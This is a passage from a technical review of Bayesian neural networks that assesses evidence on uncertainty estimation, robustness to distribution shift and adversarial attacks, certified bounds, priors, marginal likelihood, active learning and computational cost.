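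The split between noise and ignorance of the right model is less reliable than the total. Suppose 70% of the sampled networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the rest give it 0.01. The average probability, 0.70, and the total uncertainty, 0.89 bits, are about the same as in the original cat example. But each network's prediction is almost certain, so the calculation attributes only 0.08 bits to noise and 0.81 to ignorance of the right model, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 in the original example. If the photograph is simply too blurred for anyone to tell, the large epistemic figure is misleading, and a system that responds by requesting more data will waste effort.

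Researchers also disagree about how to measure the epistemic part once they have the models. Gillis and Trappenberg contrast the usual entropy calculation with measures that compare the models in pairs. For the original three models, the entropy calculation gives 0.46 bits. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models drawn at random from the posterior is 1.34 bits, because this measure rises sharply when one model contradicts another that is confident. The larger number does not mean that more is unknown, so a threshold chosen for one measure is meaningless for the other. The two measures can also rank inputs differently, so the choice between them can affect which cases a system refers to a person as the most uncertain.

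Papamarkou and colleagues cite an argument by Kirsch (2025) that posteriors over weights can also represent epistemic uncertainty poorly when a model has far more weights than the data determine. Averaging inside the network could be one cause. If a very wide network behaves like the average of 100 nearly independent smaller ones, the variance between such wide networks is about a hundredth of the variance between the small ones. Disagreement would then fall as networks grow, even without more data.

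Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found the opposite problem, uncertainty that does not go away. They restricted the inner weights of a small network to a finite list of up to 200,000 settings, which made exact inference possible. For each setting, a formula gives the posterior over the last layer, and the overall prediction is a weighted mixture of bell curves. In many cases the mixture had several separate peaks, meaning that settings that fitted the data about equally well made clearly different predictions. An approximation built around one peak would miss the others.

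Fisher and Marzouk then used a list of settings constructed to fit the training data as well as possible, and increased the network's width and the amount of data in proportion. The predictions became more uncertain despite the extra data, because the data left more undetermined in the larger network. They take this as a reason to ask whether such networks can ever "forget their priors". Their networks had two layers and used artificial data, and a continuous prior might behave differently, so the result is a warning about large networks but falls short of a proof.

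### How far exact inference answers the critics

Defenders can answer much of this evidence by blaming the approximation rather than Bayesian inference itself. Izmailov and colleagues warn against judging true Bayesian neural networks by the performance of substitutes that need less computation. This is logically correct. In the case covered by Foong and colleagues' theorem, for example, exact inference gives the uncertainty in the gap that dropout cannot. The updating failures that Pituk and colleagues found must also come from the approximations, because the exact posterior satisfies the rules of updating by construction. Sheinkman and Wade's overconfident intervals may also come from the approximation, if their chains did get stuck.

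The reply does not address the other results. D'Angelo and Henning's infinitely wide networks involve no approximate inference, and neither do Fisher and Marzouk's finite lists. In the example with 20 cats in 50 photographs, one can do the whole calculation by hand and still end up certain of a wrong model. These results come from the prior or the list of hypotheses, so a better sampler would only reproduce them more accurately. The cold posterior effect probably belongs mostly with them, since its leading explanations are problems with the likelihood and the prior.

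On this reasoning, if poor results from variational inference are weak evidence about exact inference, then so are good results from deep ensembles, except to the extent that ensembles resemble the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues' comparison suggests that the resemblance is only moderate. Among the less computationally demanding samplers they tried, those that agreed more closely with the reference were more accurate on ordinary test images. This pattern did not hold on corrupted images, where the sampler closest to the reference classified 76.4% correctly and a simpler one that agreed with the reference less often classified 78.8% correctly.

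A deployed network of this kind uses an approximation, with a prior chosen mainly for convenience. The theorem about averaging gives good reason to expect several models to predict better than one, and the experiments mostly confirm this on familiar data. It gives much less reason to trust a low uncertainty estimate on an unfamiliar input. That depends on whether the prior gives enough weight to models that fit the training data but disagree on such inputs, which has to be tested on the kinds of input the system will receive.

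## Robustness to changed data and to adversarial inputs

Proponents of Bayesian deep learning promise robustness, a word that covers two properties. A network is robust to distribution shift if it still works on data that differ from its training data, for example because a camera is out of focus or a hospital has bought a new scanner. It is robust to adversarial inputs if nobody can make it err by slightly altering an input in a way chosen to fool that particular network. A distribution shift may change an input much more, but it happens without regard to the network.

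### How the two properties come apart

A classifier can be robust to random noise but not to an adversarial change of the same size. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the sum is positive, and a certain photograph scores 1. If every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves up or down by 0.02 at random, each pixel changes the score by 0.0002. Most of these changes cancel, so the score typically moves by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. An adversary who picks the direction for each pixel can make every change lower the score, which reduces it by 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2 and flips the answer.

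Another classifier might be robust only to adversarial inputs. Suppose it labels a photograph "cat" if its average brightness is below 0.5, because the training photographs showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors. Changing each pixel by at most 0.02 moves the average by at most 0.02, so an adversary can change the label only if the average was already within about 0.02 of the threshold. But the classifier will mislabel nearly every photograph of a cat in the snow as "dog".

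Staying accurate under shift is also different from signaling a loss of accuracy. Imagine a network that is right about 95% of clear photographs and 60% of foggy ones. If its confidence on foggy photographs also drops to about 60%, it has lost accuracy but kept its calibration, and a system can refer those photographs to a person. If its confidence stays at 95%, nobody gets a warning. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The overconfident network has an error of 0.35 on foggy photographs. (A low error is not enough to make predictions useful. With ten equally common classes, a network that gave each class 10% for every image would have an error of zero.)

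The Bayesian argument about epistemic uncertainty supports only the signaling, since a less confident average need not be right more often.

### The 2019 benchmark

The first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift came from Google and DeepMind. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared an ordinary network with dropout, variational inference, deep ensembles of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference that treat only the last layer as uncertain. They also included temperature scaling, which divides a finished network's scores by one number, chosen to give good calibration on held-out familiar data. (This temperature has nothing to do with the temperature of a cold posterior.)

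The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The test images were altered in 16 ways, such as blurring or adding noise, at five intensities each. The table gives the expected calibration error over the resulting 80 test sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of those sets reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
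|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

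Deep ensembles were also the most accurate on altered images. Ovadia and colleagues found that an ordinary network with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong shifts, so the ensembles' lead did not come simply from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on altered data. Temperature scaling is the clearest example, because it worked well on the original test images but lost much of its advantage under strong shifts. On a data set of 37 million online advertisements, where the shift replaced some of the categories with random ones, it made the predicted probabilities worse than those of the uncorrected network.

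Even ensembles could make confident but wrong predictions. In one test, networks trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA received sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. The best method's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

For the Bayesian case, these results are encouraging about averaging but mixed about approximate posteriors. Variational inference was the best method under shift on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. The last-layer methods often did no better than an ordinary network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved that uncertainty in the last layer alone prevents near-certainty very far from the data. The benchmark used different approximations from theirs, but its results suggest that last-layer uncertainty may give little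 protection against a blurred photograph.

In 2019, it was natural to respond that these approximations were crude and that a more accurate posterior would be more robust, which researchers were able to test two years later.

### A better posterior with worse predictions

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior. The sampled posterior was more accurate than a single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but on the most heavily pixelated ones, which people can still recognize, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the single network.

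Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain this. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the right label for any given input stays the same. They sampled posteriors for smaller networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared them with single networks and with ensembles of ten. Here are some of their accuracies for a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits:

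| Test images | One ordinary network | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes added | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Reduced to outlines | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The three methods were nearly equal on unaltered digits, but the most faithful posterior was the worst or close to the worst on every altered set. The gaps were even larger with a different type of network. With one of the priors, the sampled posterior did no better than guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When the same type of network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, the sampled posteriors trailed both the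 single network and the ensemble by nearly 20 points.

Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 improved results with some kinds of noise but worsened them on brightened and striped digits, and it made little difference on average.

### The pixel that is always black

The explanation starts with a pixel in the corner of the handwritten digits, which is black in every training image and so always has the value zero. A unit in the network's first layer computes

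max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are pixel values, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Let x₁ be the corner pixel.

1. In training, x₁ = 0, so w₁x₁ = 0 whatever the value of w₁. The weight has no effect on any training prediction, and the likelihood does not depend on it.
2. The posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior. If the prior treats w₁ as independent of the other weights, the posterior for w₁ is therefore exactly its prior, however many images there are.
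3. Ordinary training looks for the single most probable setting. Since only the prior bears on w₁, and a bell curve centered on zero has its peak there, the most probable value is zero.
4. At test time, noise makes the corner pixel nonzero. The single network multiplies it by zero and is unaffected. Each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by a random number.

The effect adds up over many pixels. Suppose 100 pixels are always black and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in most of these experiments. If noise gives each of those pixels a value of about 1 or −1, every first-layer unit receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. That can easily be as large as the input from the digit.

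Pixels that never change are easy to remove, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two neighboring pixels always have the same value in training, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions on the training data. The data determine this sum, while the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference also affects the predictions. Networks for images usually slide one small filter over the whole picture, so no weight is tied to a particular location, but fixed linear relations among the pixels within small patches have the same effect.

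Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation. They measured the sampled first-layer weights along directions in which the training images barely vary, and found that their distribution almost exactly matched the prior. They then added noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation. The single network was very robust to this noise, but the sampled posterior was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. These results are strong evidence for the explanation because the noise experiment could easily have come out differently.

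They found a related problem with very small training sets, in which many relations hold by accident. With 50 training digits, the single network reached 66.4% and the sampled posterior 53.4%. The difference disappeared with 1,000 digits.

### Why a linear model only becomes less certain

In linear regression, a free weight does not change the average prediction. The corner pixel contributes w₁x₁, which is zero on average because w₁ is zero on average. Only the variance of the prediction grows, by x₁² times the prior variance of w₁. A Bayesian method should behave this way, keeping the same best guess but becoming less certain when an input's effect has not been observed.

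In a deep network, the contribution passes through a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the rest of the image gives a unit an input of −1, so its output should be zero. Noise in the corner adds 2 in half of the sampled networks and −2 in the other half. The outputs are max(0, 1) = 1 and max(0, −3) = 0, which average 0.5. Although the random terms cancel in the unit's average input, they still raise its average output, and later layers carry this error through to the class scores.

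Izmailov and colleagues also proved a more drastic result for an extreme case. If the weights not attached to the corner pixel are bounded and that pixel becomes bright enough, the label predicted by almost any sampled network depends only on the network's weights, not on the digit in the picture.

The calibration results partly support the argument that a network should be uncertain about strange inputs, and that the loss of accuracy results from representing this uncertainty faithfully. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the sampled posteriors were on average better calibrated than a single network. But under strong corruption they were much worse calibrated than deep ensembles, and on heavily pixelated images they were worse calibrated than even the single network. Izmailov and colleagues add that a good treatment of uncertainty should not leave a model with little idea of what an image shows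 when the image is only slightly unusual and still easy to recognize.

These results do not contradict the theorem that posterior averaging is optimal, because the theorem assumes a prior that matches how the truth came about. The usual prior does not meet that condition. It implies that a speck in the corner of an image could well change which digit the image shows, which nobody believes, and the posterior retains that implication.

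This also complicates the defense that poor results come from poor approximations. Some approximate methods are more robust here because they fail to reproduce the posterior. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a single network whose unused weights training has shrunk to near zero. Networks trained with dropout avoid it for much the same reason. Variational inference with a separate bell curve for each weight is still vulnerable to permanently black pixels, but it is less affected overall because it cannot represent the free directions that more complicated relations create.

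The single network's advantage comes from the penalty on large weights or, without a penalty, from starting training with small weights. When Izmailov and colleagues removed the penalty and started from larger weights, the single network also became less robust to most corruptions.

### Repairing the prior

If the prior causes the problem, a Bayesian can change the prior. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one based on Σ, the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much the images vary in each direction. The first-layer weights get a bell curve with mean zero and covariance

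αΣ + εI

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the training images do not vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the free weights can no longer stray far from zero. The prior uses the images but not their labels.

The covariance prior helped considerably. With it, the sampled posterior became competitive with deep ensembles for the two-layer network on digits and for a network on CIFAR-10. For a filter-based network on noisy digits, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. The prior did little for brightened or foggy digits, because those changes raise the average pixel value, and a filter responds to that if its weights don't add up to zero. Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, which fixed much of this problem but not the problem with noise. On CIFAR-10 images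 with altered contrast, the posterior with the covariance prior still did worse than a single network.

Neither prior helps with every kind of shift. In another test, ten pixels in the training images revealed the correct label, but the test images lacked this signal. The covariance prior didn't help because those pixels varied widely in training. With the ordinary Gaussian prior, the two-layer network's posterior reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for both the single network and the ensemble. For the convolutional network, accuracy was 64.3% for the posterior, 48.6% for the single network and 73.0% for the ensemble. Averaging over the posterior can therefore help with this kind of shift, though an ensemble may help more.

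The repaired prior also assumes that inputs which never varied in training do not matter. This is sensible for pixels in the corner of a picture, but it would be dangerous for a warning light that never came on while the data were collected. When the light does come on, the original prior at least produces uncertainty, whereas the repaired one makes the network ignore the light. The right behavior depends on what the input means, and the covariance matrix contains no information about that.

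### An argument that averaging cancels attacks

The best-known argument that Bayesian neural networks are robust to adversarial inputs also relies mainly on weights that the data don't determine, but in this argument those weights are supposed to help. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input harms the prediction most. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the gradient averaged over the posterior is zero in a certain limit.

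The proof assumes the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs. Real photographs, for example, make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels.

1. With unlimited data and an unlimited number of units, every fully trained network fits perfectly at every point of the surface. Moving along the surface then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient can only point away from it.
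2. Away from the surface, the data place no constraint on the network. For any network with a certain gradient at a point, there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface and has the opposite gradient at that point.
3. The two fit the data equally well. If the prior favors neither, they have the same posterior probability.
4. Their gradients cancel in the average.

The always-black pixel illustrates this. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of σ(4 + 50x), where x is the pixel's value and σ is the logistic function, and another gives it σ(4 − 50x). Both give 0.98 on the training data, where x = 0. Each network alone is easy to attack by changing x in the right direction, but a change that lowers one network's probability raises the other's. The average of the two probabilities has a slope of exactly zero at x = 0.

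However, a zero slope describes only the immediate neighborhood of a point. At x = 0.1, the two networks give about 1.00 and 0.27, so the average has fallen from 0.98 to 0.63. The theorem shows that the gradient at a data point gives an attacker no direction to follow, but harmful inputs may still exist nearby. The theorem can therefore be compatible with the results on covariate shift, where noise moved the inputs far from the surface and the free weights did a lot of damage.

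The theorem also requires infinite data, extremely wide, fully trained networks, the true posterior and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues write that this limit "is never realised in practice" and that no rigorous test exists for how close a given network comes to it.

Their experiments suggested that ordinary networks might be close enough. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. As they averaged over more samples from the posterior, up to about 100, the gradients shrank toward zero. They attacked 500 images from each set, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and compared gradient attacks with random changes of the same size. On digits, with the posterior sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy was 96% under a one-step gradient attack, 97% under a stronger, many-step attack, and 85% under random changes. On clothing,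 random changes also did more damage than either gradient attack for both posteriors.

Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that gradient attacks do not work on Bayesian networks. The figures also suggest that the attacks were failing to find harmful changes, since random changes had already reduced accuracy to 85%. Robustness depends on the worst change within the permitted size, so the failure of these attacks does not show that the networks are robust.

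*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by mostly the same team, extended the theory and experiments. It reported that Bayesian networks were also substantially more robust than ordinary ones to attacks that use no gradients.

### Re-testing the claim

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind several such claims and found errors in how the attacks had been run. Carbone and colleagues' code twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities, which distorts the loss the attack is trying to raise. It also averaged the gradients of the separate networks, although the prediction under attack was the average of the networks' outputs. Some scores were so large that the computer rounded the gradient to exactly zero, which looks the same in the results as a gradient that vanishes for the reason given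 in the theorem.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues obtained very different accuracies on digits:

| Posterior | Attack | Originally reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | Many steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

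The two tests may have permitted changes of different sizes, so the table alone does not show how much of the drop came from the errors. Feng and colleagues therefore also trained their own networks, using four Bayesian methods, and attacked them with changes of the sizes usual in this field. On images of digits, accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 99.3% to 0.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 99.3% to 1.1% for an ordinary network. On images of clothing, accuracy fell to 6.7% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 8.0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, variational inference, dropout and an ordinary network all ended between 4% and 6%. Smaller changes did less damage, but Bayesian and ordinary networks still did not differ significantly.

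Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it does not explain the reported experiments, because the robustness disappeared once they fixed the code. Their results also weaken the evidence from gradient-free attacks. A network is robust only if no permitted change to its input defeats it, so a single successful attack shows that it is not robust, even if many other attacks failed.

A Bayesian network that mislabels attacked images might still be uncertain about them. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, let the network reject those it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the network classified every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, perfect detection would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detection 12.5%. Against an attack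 aimed at both the label and the uncertainty, dropout and the two variational methods scored between 17% and 30% on all three image collections, which means they mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, scoring 60% on digits and 41% on clothing. A more faithful posterior therefore seems to help somewhat, but it is still a weak detector.

Detection of unfamiliar inputs failed similarly. Feng and colleagues slightly altered pictures of clothing so that networks trained on digits were more certain about the altered pictures than about real digits. Detection scores for dropout and the variational methods fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20%. The score for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 47%, a little worse than random rejection. If a system refers uncertain cases to a person, an attacker can therefore target its uncertainty estimate, even without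 caring which label it assigns.

These experiments leave open whether Bayesian networks could be robust under other conditions. The networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had only about 100,000 weights, and the theorem assumes infinite data, which nobody has. The attackers also had full access to the network and could draw samples from its posterior, which real attackers often cannot do. On this evidence, though, Bayesian networks are not inherently robust. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples and does not require a posterior, is the only defense that has held up against attacks of the usual strength, according to Feng and colleagues.

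### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every input in a given region, such as all images that differ from a certain photograph by at most 0.01 in each pixel. It therefore proves that every attack within that region will fail, whereas an unsuccessful attack doesn't rule out a better one. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) develops certificates for two properties of Bayesian networks.

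Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that gives an acceptable output everywhere in the region. Decision robustness holds if the averaged prediction leads to the right decision everywhere in the region. In the earlier example of three models with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the photograph shows a cat. If the first two models answer "cat" for every image in the region and the third does not, probabilistic robustness is 0.8. If the three models' probabilities of "cat" are at least 0.9, 0.55 and 0.05 throughout the region, their average is at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.625. This is above one half, so the decision is "cat" everywhere in the region.

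A real posterior covers a continuum of networks, so Wicker and colleagues check whole boxes of weights at once. They draw a setting of the weights, allow each weight a small range around its value, and calculate the range of outputs that these weights and the permitted inputs could produce. For example, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times an input between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a product between 0.36 and 0.66. They carry such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range contains only acceptable outputs, every network in the box is safe, and the posterior probability of the box counts toward the guarantee. The method cannot certify a network that isn't robust, but it may fail to certify one that is, because the ranges become wider than necessary at each step.

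The most complete demonstration concerned advice to aircraft on a collision course. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and analyzed 40 small networks, each with about 5,000 weights. In about 74% of the regions, they could guarantee that more than 98% of the posterior gave the right advice throughout. In about 20%, they could guarantee that less than 5% of the posterior did. The remaining 6% were undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so a good deal of its correct advice was not robust. Testing the system with attacks could not have established this for every possible encounter.

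Certificates can also guarantee that a network stays uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Wicker and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on digits. They showed that changing each pixel of a picture of clothing by up to 0.06 could not, on average, make the network give a confident answer. For changes of up to 0.10, they could guarantee nothing. The successful attacks by Feng and colleagues are consistent with this result because they allowed larger changes, up to 0.1 on clothing and 0.3 on digits, and used networks without special training.

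Guarantees get weaker and take more computation as networks grow, because the ranges must cover the weights as well as the inputs. The number of boxes needed for a given precision rises with the square of the number of hidden units. The largest network that Wicker and colleagues certified had 471,000 weights and distinguished two kinds of German traffic sign. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, they certified the correct answer for 53.8% of 250 test images. They had to train this network specially for robustness, and it classified only 72% of the test images correctly. A network trained with the same Bayesian method but without the robustness training classified 98% correctly, but they could not certify its answer or its uncertainty for any image.

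## Efficiency in data and in computation

Bayesian neural networks usually take more computation than ordinary ones to train, use and certify. Proponents count data efficiency among their benefits, because a Bayesian network should reach a given accuracy with fewer labeled examples. Whether that would justify the extra computation depends largely on the cost of labeling.

Bayesian methods are supposed to need less data because they can use informative priors and choose better examples to label. The marginal likelihood, p(D) in Bayes's theorem, is also supposed to save data, because it penalizes needless complexity without a separate validation set.

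### What a prior is worth in examples

In simple models, one can express the value of a prior as a number of examples. Suppose we are estimating an average from measurements with variance σ², and our prior for it is a bell curve with center m and variance τ². After n measurements with mean x̄, the center of the posterior is

(km + nx̄) / (k + n), where k = σ²/τ²

The prior acts like k extra measurements that all came out at m. If σ² = 100 and τ² = 4, then k = 25, so ten measurements with a sound prior are on average as good as 35 without one. But if m is wrong by 10, the estimate from ten measurements will be off by about 7 on average. With 1,000 measurements that error shrinks to 0.24, but a good prior no longer helps much either.

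The usual prior on network weights, a bell curve around zero for each weight, contains hardly any knowledge about photographs, so one should not expect it to replace many of them. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, built a more informative one from a pretrained network, meaning one that somebody has already trained on a large general collection. Ordinary practice uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point for training on the new task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues turned them into a prior in three steps:

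1. They continued the original training for a short time and recorded how the weights moved. They then fitted a bell curve to these weights, including the correlations between them.
2. They widened the bell curve by a factor chosen on held-out examples from the new task, because certainty about the old task does not imply certainty about the new one.
3. They used the result as the prior for the new task, and either looked for the peak of the posterior or sampled from it.

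Sampling with the learned prior generally did best on four image datasets, followed by ordinary training with the learned prior, ordinary use of pretrained weights, and sampling with the usual prior. The learned priors had the largest advantage over the alternatives when the new task had an intermediate number of examples.

This ranking suggests that most of the saving came from the prior rather than the averaging. Averaging without pretrained knowledge was less accurate than pretrained knowledge without averaging (though on CIFAR-10 it had the better log loss, because the ordinary network was overconfident). Finding only the peak of the posterior also gives much of the benefit, with essentially the same amount of computation as ordinary training. The pretrained knowledge itself required more than a million other photographs.

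### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood of a type of model M is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over its prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

Suppose ten coin tosses give six heads. A model that assumes a fair coin gives this exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024, or 0.00098. A more flexible model allows any bias, with all values equally probable beforehand. Its best setting, a bias of 0.6, fits better than the fair coin, with a probability of 0.00119. But its marginal likelihood, the average probability over all settings, is only 1/2,310, or 0.00043, because most settings fit badly. The comparison therefore favors the fair coin by more than two to one. With nine heads, the flexible model's marginal likelihood is 1/110, and the comparison favors it by about nine to one.

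A flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible data sets, so it can't give much to any one of them. The marginal likelihood therefore has a built-in penalty on complexity. Researchers usually choose settings such as regularization strength by holding back some labeled examples, so using the marginal likelihood instead could save data. With 200 labeled scans, holding back 50 leaves 150 for training, whereas the marginal likelihood can use all 200 for both training and choosing settings. David MacKay brought this approach to neural networks in 1992.

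The marginal likelihood depends heavily on the width of the prior, and this weakness matters for large networks. If the data determine 1,000 weights precisely, doubling the width of an already wide prior halves the prior density at each weight's value. This lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 1,000 bits, although the posterior and its predictions hardly change. A comparison between two networks can therefore depend on a prior that nobody strongly believes in.

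The integral is also hard to compute. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, estimated it with a version of the Laplace approximation. He found that training on random batches, stopping training early and using layers that normalize their inputs, all standard practices, interfered with the estimate, and he developed corrections for each. The integral does penalize complexity, but in deep learning the penalty is approximated, and the approximation needs some care.

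### Asking for the most informative label

In active learning, a system starts with a few labeled examples and a large pool of unlabeled ones, and repeatedly asks a person to label those with the highest score. The best-known Bayesian score is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011:

I(y; w | x, D) = H[ p(y | x, D) ] − E[ H[ p(y | x, w) ] ]

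Here H is the entropy and E is the average over the posterior. The right side is the formula for epistemic uncertainty that gave 0.46 bits for the cat photograph.

The left side is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we expect learning one to reduce our uncertainty about the other. We can use the cat example to check that the two sides agree. Before anyone checks the photograph, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three models have an entropy of 1.485 bits. Afterwards, the entropy will be 1.001 bits if the photograph shows a cat and 1.076 if it doesn't, or 1.024 on average. The expected reduction is again 0.46 bits. So we should learn the most about which model is right from the label of the example with the highest BALD score.

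Plain entropy lacks this property. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which every model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two labels. The entropy is then one bit, the maximum for two labels, but BALD is zero because the label would not favor any model over another.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) tested several scores for choosing which images of handwritten digits to label, using dropout to approximate the posterior. They started with 20 labeled images, added ten at a time and retrained after each addition.

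| Score | Labels needed for 10% error | Labels needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 165 | 355 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

Choosing which examples to label by BALD cut the number of labels needed to reach 5% error by 60%. The variation ratio, which is one minus the highest averaged probability, cut it slightly more, even though it doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. That distinction may matter little for digits, because few of them are ambiguous. Averaging did seem to help, since Gal and colleagues got worse results when they used a single network without it.

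They also tried BALD on 900 images of skin lesions, some cancerous. It improved the classifier faster than random choice and picked out more of the cancers. Variation ratios failed here because they gave every image in the pool the same score. However, results differed widely between two random choices of test images, and each experiment took 20 hours.

### Later tests against simple baselines

BALD can overcount information when a system requests many labels at once, because it scores each example separately. Suppose the pool contains ten near-copies of the cat photograph. Each scores 0.46 bits, so together they seem to offer 4.6 bits, but there are only 1.485 bits to learn about the three models. *BatchBALD* (2019) reports that BALD's performance on digits dropped substantially as the number of labels per request rose from 1 to 40. On EMNIST, a larger collection that includes handwritten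 letters, BALD did not beat random choice. The paper's method, which scores the whole batch jointly so that duplicates add little, did.

Later comparisons give mixed results for BALD. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that it outperformed plain entropy. In *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026), it was only slightly better than random choice on handwritten letters but clearly better on film reviews.

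Simple scores that need no posterior have generally done well against more elaborate ones. On tabular data, *Is margin all you need?* (2022) found that the gap between a classifier's two highest probabilities matched or beat every other score in almost all situations. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) compared well-known methods for deep networks and found that none decisively beat entropy and some did not consistently beat random choice. In some tests in *When Active Learning Fails* (2025), choosing materials at random worked at least as well as choosing those on which a committee of models disagreed most. The paper's title attributes such failures to poor uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs, where active learning most needs good ones.

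Results with language models are also mixed. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found that random selection needed 33% to 100% more training data than the best selection methods. The most successful score for choosing examples was the model's loss on its own answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on models of up to 7 billion weights, trained on pairs of answers, one of which a judge had preferred. Compared with random pairs, active selection did not meaningfully increase how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model from occasional large losses of general ability. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have already learned so much that almost any examples will do.

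Neither language-model study used BALD, so both tested active learning rather than Bayesian inference. Together, these results support choosing examples by some measure of uncertainty on certain tasks, but they give much weaker support to the idea that the measure has to come from a posterior over weights.

### What the computation costs

The table gives rough costs as multiples of one ordinary network.

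| Method | Training | Storage | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 1, plus a few passes over the data | 1, plus the curvature | 1 or more |
| Variational inference, separate bell curves | 1 or more | 2 | 1 per sample |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sampling by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | 5 | 10 | 10 |
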